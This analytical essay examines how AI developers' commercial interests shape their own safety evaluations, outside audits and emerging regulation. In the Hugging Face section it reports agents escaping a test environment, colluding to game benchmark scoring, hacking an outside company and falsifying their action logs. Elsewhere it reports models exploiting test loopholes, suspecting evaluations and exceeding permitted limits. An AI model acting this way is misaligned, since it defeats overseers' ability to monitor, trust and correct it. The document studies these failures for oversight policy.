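| Write the system card | Say little about failures | Lead with records |
| Decide on release | Sell the model at once | Offer it first to a chosen few |

AI developers have a commercial interest in the results of their own tests. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that a high place on benchmark leaderboards can help a company win customers and hire engineers, and that OpenAI may sell shares to the public in 2027. Finding a model too dangerous to release would delay revenue while competitors kept selling. But it can be good publicity for a company to find that its model is dangerous and that it has the model under control.

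A company may also help create the test. In late 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored less than 2%. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had paid to develop the benchmark and had apparently told its maker, Epoch AI, not to disclose this until the announcement. Readers of the score had reason to want to know who had paid for the test, although paying for a hard test is not cheating.

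### GPT-6 Astra and the choice of yardstick

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and finish in as few moves as possible. ARC Prize, the foundation that made the games, checked that people can solve all of them. A model plays through a "harness", software that shows it the game and controls what it remembers from one move to the next.

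In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI argued that ARC Prize's standard harness understated what its models could do. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest part of a game's record once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long record instead of cutting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

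OpenAI's argument has merit, because its customers can use both settings. ARC Prize also had a good reason to use a minimal harness, because it treats every company's model alike. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for both harnesses. The "Provider Adapter" harness in the last column keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction.

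| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made more difference than the reasoning effort. Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off than in the standard harness at maximum effort.

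OpenAI announced in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score." Its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to TNW's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. ARC Prize, which launched the benchmark, called the results a major milestone and confirmed that Astra usually needed fewer moves than a typical person, but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI." It had said at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it expects a future AGI to solve the games with the standard harness, with which Astra fell well short.

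OpenAI's launch table puts 99.9% for Astra beside 7.8% for Sol, but the two models ran with different harnesses. Astra used OpenAI's own, according to a footnote to the table, while Sol used the standard one, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. Astra's scores of 99.9% and 62.7% are both accurate. The first is more relevant to a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's settings, and the second is the right one for comparing models.

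OpenAI had shown in July how much this matters. If the two settings raised Sol's official score by the same proportion as its score on the public games, Sol would get about 22%, still far behind Astra. The table's comparison with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at 30.2%, is less reliable. TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, though Nvidia may have done more than change two settings.

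ARC Prize also has a stake in the results, since it designed the standard harness and its benchmark would be less useful if models solved it. But it published both the score favorable to OpenAI and the one that wasn't, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now describes both setups.

OpenAI also reports each model's best score at any level of effort. The draft it gave journalists before the launch listed 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, which matches Astra's score at maximum effort. The published 99.9% is the best of six effort levels. The gain here is tiny, but the practice can matter more on a noisier test. Suppose effort makes no difference, a model's true score is 50%, and each run is typically off by 3 points. The best of six runs will then average about 54%, while an equally good competitor that gets only one run will average 50%.

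Other numbers in the post changed after OpenAI published it. Forlini compared archived copies and found that Astra's rate of hallucination, or false claims, on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2%. The FrontierMath score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 dropped from 87.8% to 78%. A later version of the post restored both original figures. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. An engineer at Snorkel AI, which works on evaluation, told Forlini that late changes are normal. Some of the changes favored Anthropic. They look more like haste than a plan to deceive, although several of the temporary errors favored Astra.

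Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, made the more lasting criticism that Astra's system card does not give the number of questions in the hallucination test. With 1,000 questions, rates of 4.2% and 2% would mean 42 errors and 20, a difference probably too large to be due to chance. With 100 questions, they would mean about four errors and two, too small a difference to support any conclusion.

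The choice of setup matters more when a test measures a dangerous ability. One of OpenAI's internal tests measures whether a model can turn newly discovered software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's post first reported a score of 5.5% for Sol, then 11.5%. OpenAI told Forlini it might go back to 5.5% because customers cannot buy the level of reasoning behind the higher score. But 11.5% is the better figure for judging danger, because OpenAI's staff or anyone who stole the model could use that level, though going back to 5.5% is sensible for a product comparison.

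A company would make its model look both more capable and safer than it is if it gave the model every advantage on the benchmarks it advertises but only a basic setup on the dangerous tasks. OpenAI did not do this in Astra's main hacking tests, for which it removed the safeguards it uses in production. But its July experiment shows that a developer can understate a model's ability by a factor of three without meaning to.

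### Thresholds that the developer can rewrite

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if a model became dangerous before the company had adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

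Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that one reason for the change was that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not keep one-sided commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead."

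Karnofsky's admission is partly against Anthropic's interest, because it gives outsiders a reason to doubt the company's earlier findings. It also supports the change he was defending. He has a point, since a rule that could ruin a company gives its staff a strong motive to find that the rule does not apply. Without the rule, Anthropic risks less by admitting a danger, but it is also committed to doing less about it.

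Anthropic has since also changed its definition of a danger. The original test in its policy was whether a model could significantly help people trying to make new biological or chemical weapons. In version 3.3, the test is whether the model can stand in for the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects that this bar is strictly higher and that access to specialists may not be the main obstacle. He notes that the policy describes the change as a revision, but the Opus 4.8 system card calls it a clarification. The contents page of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for automating AI research.

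A company ought to revise its thresholds as it learns more, and the new wording may describe the danger better. But Anthropic already had Mythos, a stronger model than Opus 4.8, when it published results under the new wording, so it was setting the threshold with some knowledge of how its models would do. It could have removed most of the suspicion by reporting for a while whether each model crossed the old threshold as well as the new one.

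xAI, Elon Musk's company, kept its threshold but found an exception. In August 2025 it adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the rule did not cover a model meant for coding. Gallagher argues that loss of control is arguably a greater risk with a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do.

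The Midas Project's most serious allegation concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first it classified as having "High" ability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project says that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI wrote at the start of the system card that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

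According to Gallagher, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for a model that could also act on its own over long periods. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, each examined the text and concluded that it was not ambiguous.

OpenAI may be telling the truth about what it intended, since companies do write rules badly. But on its reading, the safeguards apply only to models that can act on their own for long periods, and OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure that ability. This gap in its testing therefore favors release. A cautious company would assume the ability was present until it had a test that could rule it out.

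Nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to settle the disagreement before the launch. A company could at least take such disputes away from the people in charge of the product. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes auditors who would work inside the company but report to its board, as internal auditors do at banks. They could see more than most outsiders, but they would still work for the company they were judging. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was then checking whether developers complied with their own frameworks.

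### Anthropic's verdict on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), starts with the model's performance and lower price (40% cheaper to run than Opus 5) and presents safety as another improvement. The detailed findings are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 could help make known biological and chemical weapons but had not reached the threshold for new ones. The model had several of the weaknesses that had kept an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, below that threshold. Anthropic wrote that these "limit its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise," the standard it had introduced in version 3.3. The finding may well be right, but readers cannot tell from it whether Opus 5.5 would have crossed the original threshold.

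Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing the company's scientists and engineers in AI research. Anthropic's internal measures did not show that AI had doubled the pace of development for a sustained period. The company had reported days earlier, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

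Both statements can be true. Suppose the 26% of the work that Claude does used to take 26% of the staff's time and now takes none. The other 74% would still take as long as before, so the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, the staff would also have to do the rest about one and a half times as fast. Anthropic's measures may not work this way, but Claude doing a large share of the work does not by itself mean that the pace has doubled.

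Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to rate who was leading the work, an understandable choice because people could hardly read so much material. But a model may be too generous to work that resembles its own, which would inflate the 26% figure. Anthropic could check this by having people rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings. It is unclear whether the company benefits more from a high figure or a low one. A high figure helps Anthropic market Claude and supports Amodei's argument that the industry should control its pace, but it also brings the company closer to a threshold that would require stronger safeguards.

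Claude also helps judge its own risks. The August *Risk Report*'s chapter on whether Anthropic's models might be misaligned includes a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment." Such a review could be useful if Claude found a mistake, but its approval is much less useful because a misaligned model would have good reason to approve.

Formal tests increasingly fail to settle these questions because the models do too well on them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic could not use its tests to rule out a higher level of AI research ability in Opus 4.6, so it relied partly on a survey of its own employees. By July, he wrote in *Claude Opus 5* that the model had reached the top of the autonomy tests and that the company was "going on vibes." The weapons laboratories also relied on their staff's judgment, but their staff had results from about 1,000 nuclear tests to inform it. Despite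 his complaints, Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic could release Opus 4.6 and thought other companies' procedures were worse.

Anthropic adds in the system card that outside testing was consistent with its finding on AI research. METR (2026), an independent group that did some of this testing, says that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

Misalignment is harder to test because the model may behave better when it suspects a test. Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 through nearly 2,000 simulated situations and reported that it tried to get around its limits about 85% less often than Opus 5. According to Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026), the company also said there were signs that the model often suspected it was being evaluated. So the improvement could come from better behavior, better recognition of tests,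 or both. Anthropic could learn more by comparing the model's behavior in situations it took to be real with its behavior in those it suspected were tests.

Anthropic disclosed awkward results. Before it added its usual safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison when tested as an agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer). Over the year, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, from "very low but not negligible" for Opus 4.6 to "low" by August. METR (2026) agreed with the earlier judgment but criticized some of the reasoning. These admissions make the system card more believable, but they did Anthropic little harm, because none of them stopped or delayed a release.

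### Findings that cost the developer something

OpenAI's launch of Astra is a better test of whether a developer will report bad news that costs it money. The company announced that Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Experts who tested the model without its safeguards found that it could use previously unknown flaws to break into well-protected web browsers. The public version therefore refuses advanced tasks that some security companies would have paid for, such as writing a program to prove that a flaw is exploitable. Its extra safety checks also sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

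But the Critical rating was also good advertising. In the same post, OpenAI boasted that Astra was state of the art in cybersecurity and had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting software flaws. It also planned to give more defenders access, with looser safeguards, within weeks. If OpenAI had only wanted to impress customers, it could have published the score without declaring that Astra had crossed the company's own threshold. The restrictions are therefore stronger evidence of candor than the rating, and they will remain so only if OpenAI loosens them for good reasons.

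OpenAI had less to gain from another finding, that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. Developers read this reasoning to catch a model planning something it shouldn't, so the change weakens one of OpenAI's own safeguards. OpenAI attributed the change partly to Astra's ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. That explanation is flattering, but being harder to monitor would not help sell the model.

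The launch table also shows Astra behind Claude Fable 5.1 on two well-known measures. Astra scored 61.2 to Fable's 65.7 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and 57.2% to 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. OpenAI deserves a little credit for including these results, although anyone could have looked up the first one, so omitting it would have been embarrassing.

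A developer's disclosure carries more weight if nobody else could have made it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion, so OpenAI could not have counted on keeping it secret. Anthropic then searched its records and reported that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, in intrusions that nobody had detected when they happened.

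Anthropic's disclosure is therefore the stronger example, although the news about OpenAI had made silence riskier. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, credit both companies for coming forward. They add that the public cannot know what other incidents a company may have kept to itself.

At the end of September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within what it was permitted to do in internal tests. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. A developer's own tests apparently kept a product off the market, which is evidence against the view that commercial pressure always wins.

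The decision went against OpenAI's immediate interest in selling a new model, but perhaps not its longer-term interest. After the Hugging Face attack, a second incident involving a public model could have hurt the company far more than a delay, especially with a share sale in prospect. OpenAI also still had the original Astra to sell. This doesn't make the finding less reliable, since a company that fears the consequences of a bad release has a good reason to test honestly. That fear would protect less well against harms that nobody could trace to the model or that appeared only years later.

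OpenAI's shelving of Astra's successor also shows that one model's test results may reveal little about the next model. When OpenAI launched Astra, it advertised a new test, inspired by the Hugging Face attack, of whether a model would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in none. Within a month, OpenAI was holding back the successor because it failed to stay within its limits.

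## Outside auditors and evaluators of AI developers

Frontier developers also let outsiders test some of their models before release. Among the independent groups, METR examines what a model can do on its own, and Apollo Research looks for signs that a model deceives people. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models, largely in confidence. The developer usually invites the evaluator, decides how much the evaluator may see and has a say in what the evaluator publishes.

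### Who pays and who publishes

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes three kinds of work for outsiders in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Outsiders can check the developer's own tests, test the model by other methods, or supply expertise the company lacks. Checking the company's tests may expose a bad method, but the company has still decided what to look for. An evaluator with different methods is more likely to find a danger that nobody at the company thought of.

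OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives an example of the first kind. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible. Few outsiders had the computers or staff to repeat this work, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review it instead. It changed its training method on their advice and published its reasons for rejecting some of their other recommendations.

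OpenAI offers to pay all its outside evaluators, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. The payment never depends on the result. Evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI must approve in writing anything they publish from the work. OpenAI describes this review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But under the contract excerpts it released, both the evaluator's results and the contract's terms are confidential, so an evaluator who found the terms too strict would need OpenAI's permission to quote them.

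Paying an evaluator the same fee for favorable and unfavorable findings removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the evaluator still has an interest in being invited back. That interest matters more to a small organization with few other ways to see an unreleased model.

### What evaluators get to see

An evaluator's findings depend heavily on how closely they can examine the model. With "black-box" access, an evaluator can only ask questions and read the model's answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. With "grey-box" access, they can also see some of the numbers inside the model, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. With "white-box" access, they can examine all the internal workings and retrain the model.

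Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, combine these with the amount of information the company provides to define three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
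| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a large jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the evaluation |

Outside evaluators' access to a model before its release ranges from none to more than 20 working days. Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

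Charnock and colleagues argue that more access reduces both missed dangers and false alarms. Missed dangers are the greater worry when time is short, because an evaluator who has not found the right way to prompt a model will conclude that it lacks an ability it has. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a British test of hacking ability in which performance rose by up to 59% when models could use ten times as much text. Performance was still rising when the evaluators reached their limit.

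More access can also change how an evaluator interprets a result. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when it had reason to think a high score could block its release. The model answered correctly. OpenAI had also let Apollo read the model's reasoning, and in 52% of those samples Apollo found at least moderate signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested, which made the correct answers less reassuring. If Apollo had seen only the answers, it could not have reported those signs.

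METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 shows how much the evaluator's judgment matters. METR estimates the length of tasks, measured by how long they take a human, that a model can complete with about a 50% success rate. Its first estimate was roughly 13 hours. METR's staff then read the transcripts and found the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting loopholes in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

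OpenAI now advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least one test with its own coding agent, Codex. This is sensible, since its July experiment with two settings showed that a poor setup can badly understate a model's abilities. But it also makes evaluators depend on the developer for part of their method, and they could easily miss a technique that OpenAI forgot to mention.

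### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

The most detailed public example of outside scrutiny followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to investigate what the agents had done. They published their findings on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026).

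OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and they began to cooperate on ways to get a passing score anyway. About 700 went on to take part in the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scoring worked and less at stealing the answers.

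The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, because they expected the scorer to read those records. The investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI had apparently never built the check the agents were trying to evade. But transcripts are the main evidence in this kind of inquiry, so future investigators will need a second record that the agents cannot access.

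OpenAI set the dates the inquiry would cover. The inquiry left out earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent another attack. The investigators could therefore establish what the agents did in July, but not whether those plans would work.

The company was more generous with access. It had planned to host the investigators on its premises for two days, but after they reported gaps in the data, it invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. The extra time helped, because until the third visit the investigators had mistaken the name of one of the leading agents for a phase of a project.

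METR took no fee, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The investigators had too much material to read, so they used AI to analyze most of it. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the attack, and that they could not rule out that it had misled them. Greenblatt himself called the result a "slop-vestigation." The investigators could have rechecked a sample of the transcripts with a competitor's model, although OpenAI would have had to allow this.

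OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over a hundred. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had made any important cuts that the report did not note. They wrote that, except where noted, it had "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." Readers cannot see the removed material, so they have to rely on the investigators' assessment of the cuts.

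In a footnote, the investigators admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Because the admission is against their interest, I find it more informative than a general assurance of independence. It also shows the main weakness of voluntary access, which is that investigators need the next company to agree to let them in.

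A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted outsiders to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. METR has since called for independent inquiries into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training had encouraged the behavior and whether the developer's remedy would fix it. METR estimates that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

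### Auditing a whole company

An evaluator usually examines one model, and an investigator examines one incident. An auditor would also look at how a developer protects its models from theft and uses them internally, and how its executives make decisions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes such audits and defines four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves.

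AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice and is the recommended minimum for frontier AI in general. At AAL-2, the proposed near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out deception by the company about anything significant. The weapons laboratories' own reviews would probably fall short of that standard too, because Livermore's teams have to rely on test records that Los Alamos produced.

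Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit. They also want standard contracts, which would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people who move between auditors and developers, in either direction, can work on an audit. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's choices. They would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when one of those assumptions stopped being true, for example because the company had changed the model.

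They also propose an "auditor of auditors," modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The proposed body could withdraw accreditation from auditors that did poor work.

Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that test or audit AI, including METR, Apollo and Brundage's institute, AVERI. These organizations would have more work if governments took the paper's advice. That is a fair reason to scrutinize the claim that companies need more auditing, but a much weaker reason to doubt the independence rules, which would mostly restrict the auditors themselves.

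### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator with grey-box access might work out a model's size and structure from its probabilities. Evaluators often test a version without safeguards, which would be useful to criminals if it leaked. Evaluators may also work for several companies and carry what they learn at one to another, even unintentionally.

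The Frontier Model Forum adds that few outside groups can yet do this work rigorously and securely, and that outside tests should complement a company's own tests, not replace them. Employees know their company's model better than outsiders do, as the weapons laboratories' staff know their warheads. A company may also have nobody free to supervise outside testers in the last weeks before a release.

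Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods other industries already use, such as secure reading rooms, temporary accounts, and software that lets an evaluator run an analysis without copying the model. These measures take time and money, but OpenAI shared over a thousand sensitive transcripts at short notice during a crisis.

The security argument is strongest for the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and for details that would help someone attack it. It does not justify letting the company choose the evaluator or approve the conclusions. A company could let a regulator choose among evaluators it has vetted for security, and redact only material on an agreed list.

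### Hiring the referee

Many proposals for regulating AI would have the government license private "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which would compete to certify developers. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed an early version of the idea. Its supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than a government agency would and can update their standards faster.

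AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay their verifiers. Verifiers would then compete to please the companies, which would not necessarily protect the public.

The careful assessor in the earlier invented example passed 95% of sound designs and 20% of faulty ones. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a serious fault, and three auditors are each as accurate as that assessor, with independent errors. If the company hires one auditor and the model passes, the chance of a fault falls to 2.3%. If the company can try a second and a third auditor after a failure and publish only the pass, a faulty model has a 49% chance of passing, and the chance of a fault after a pass is 5.1%. The risk is higher even though every auditor is honest, because the company chooses which result the public sees. If all three auditors must publish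 and all three pass the model, the chance of a fault is about 0.1%.

Licensing can prevent some of this if the license requires auditors to report every engagement, including those a company ends early, but a licensed auditor can still hope for repeat business.

Mandatory liability insurance would give the evaluator a reason to be strict, because an insurer that underestimates a danger has to pay for the harm. Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory program in which developers of large models would pay a fee for each training run, priced according to its risk. Insurers may also value safety more than their customers do. A homeowner who fireproofs a house pays the whole cost while the neighbors share the benefit, but a company that insures the entire street gains from all of it, as the Institute for Law and AI points out. (Trout's affiliation in Brundage and colleagues' paper is the AI Underwriting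 Company, so he too has a possible interest in his remedy.)

Insurers do not seem eager to take the job. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes this partly to insurers' inability to see which models a customer uses or whether its safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still had no good way to verify their customers' precautions. Insurers would therefore need auditors, and someone would have to choose those auditors.

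A private insurer also cannot lose more than it owns. If an insurer with $10 billion covered a $1 trillion disaster, it would pay for only 1% of the damage, so it would have too little reason to prevent the worst cases. A government program could cover more, but taxpayers would carry the risk if its premiums were too low.

Public funding would break the link between developer and evaluator most directly. A government could charge every developer a fee, choose the evaluators and pay them from the proceeds. But public money does not guarantee independence. The agency that paid for JASON's plutonium studies redacted the findings of the latest one. The evaluators' budget and their right to publish would have to be outside the control of any agency promoting the technology.

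### What governments require and companies have promised

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that begin to regulate AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to get an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 allows only auditors on a new public register to check an AI system's internal controls for compliance with state law. These auditors may not judge their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the matter at the audited company within the past 12 months. The law also bans any financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's objectivity. This ban presumably does not cover the ordinary audit fee, since otherwise no company could hire an auditor.

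SB 813 lets auditors apply for a higher status as independent verification organizations (IVOs). If someone sues a company over harm from its model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. AI Frontiers describes an earlier version that would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits. The weaker wording reduces developers' incentive both to seek an audit and to look for an easy one.

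An executive order of September 18 brought the preparations forward. The state must publish the criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, and finish the main work on the register by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

California's 2025 law on frontier AI originally required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to satisfy opponents, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a software trade association opposed even the voluntary system, arguing that it would add one state's rules to national and international standards that were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills.

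On November 18, 2026, California published recommendations that would go much further. Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state would set the minimum standards and could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. Hadfield was one of the four outside advisers. None of the recommendations is law yet.

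Connecticut enacted a pilot program in spring 2026 that lets the state approve up to five IVOs. In July, members of the U.S. House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers.

The European Union has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer that refuses access. The act set August 2, 2026, as the start date for enforcement. The Next Web reports that a 60-member scientific panel, established on June 1, can trigger an investigation by issuing an alert about a specific risk.

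The Commission can therefore choose an evaluator without the developer's consent. For routine testing, companies that sign a separate EU code of practice are expected to give outsiders "appropriate" access, a term the code does not define exactly. Charnock and colleagues proposed their access levels partly to fill this gap.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press reported that the accord was voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

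Two and a half weeks earlier, Amodei had committed Anthropic to "embedded" outside evaluators, who would work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator could learn about a problem months before a release, while it is still easy to fix. But if the company selects and pays these evaluators and vets what they publish, they will have the same conflict of interest as current evaluators, and closer friendships with the company's staff.

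### The weapons laboratories' checks applied to AI

| Check | Weapons laboratories | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Review by a rival | Los Alamos and Livermore model each other's warheads from secret data | OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 |
| Expert customer | The military sets requirements, and Strategic Command's advisers question the laboratories every year | Most customers first see a model when it goes on sale |
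| Named signatory | Each director signs a yearly letter to the president | Executives approve releases, usually without a signed public finding |
| Reports passed on unaltered | The law protects the directors' letters but not the reviewers' reports | Developers often approve or redact what outsiders publish |

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on several of the other's models and published the results. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. It also reported that OpenAI's o3 did at least as well as Claude Opus 4 on most of its alignment tests, a finding that did not serve Anthropic's commercial interest. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of false claims, which reduced their errors but made them less useful.

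The exercise was much shallower than INWAP, in which the visiting laboratory studies a warhead's secret design. Both companies tested models with some safeguards relaxed, but the models were already on sale, so neither company could have stopped a dangerous release. However, the companies published their criticism, while an INWAP team gives its report to the director of the laboratory it has reviewed.

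AI developers have no close equivalent to the military, an expert customer that writes a warhead's requirements and can refuse delivery. A large bank may test a model thoroughly for its own purposes, but it has little reason to check whether the model would help a stranger make a weapon. Most of the people such a weapon would harm are not the developer's customers. Government testers can fill some of this gap if they see the model early and can delay its release.

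AB 1405 will require a signed and dated statement in each covered audit report, so California will at least have a named auditor to hold responsible. Requiring the same of a developer's chief executive would be easy. A signature should also mean more for an AI model than for a nuclear warhead, because millions of people will soon use the model and some of its faults will appear within weeks instead of decades.

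The weapons laboratories have a stronger rule against altering reports than AI developers do, but Congress gets only a summary of their reviewers' findings. The public could read what the METR and Redwood investigators wrote, except for cuts that the investigators had described or judged unimportant. A law could combine the two protections by requiring developers to send outside findings to a regulator uncut and to publish a version with limited redactions.

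Los Alamos and Livermore have the same funder, whereas an AI company can win customers when a competitor's model looks unsafe. AI companies therefore have a stronger reason than the laboratories to report a rival's faults, and a stronger reason to refuse a rival access. But they also share an interest in avoiding strict regulation, and might soften their findings about each other if harsh ones seemed likely to lead to it.

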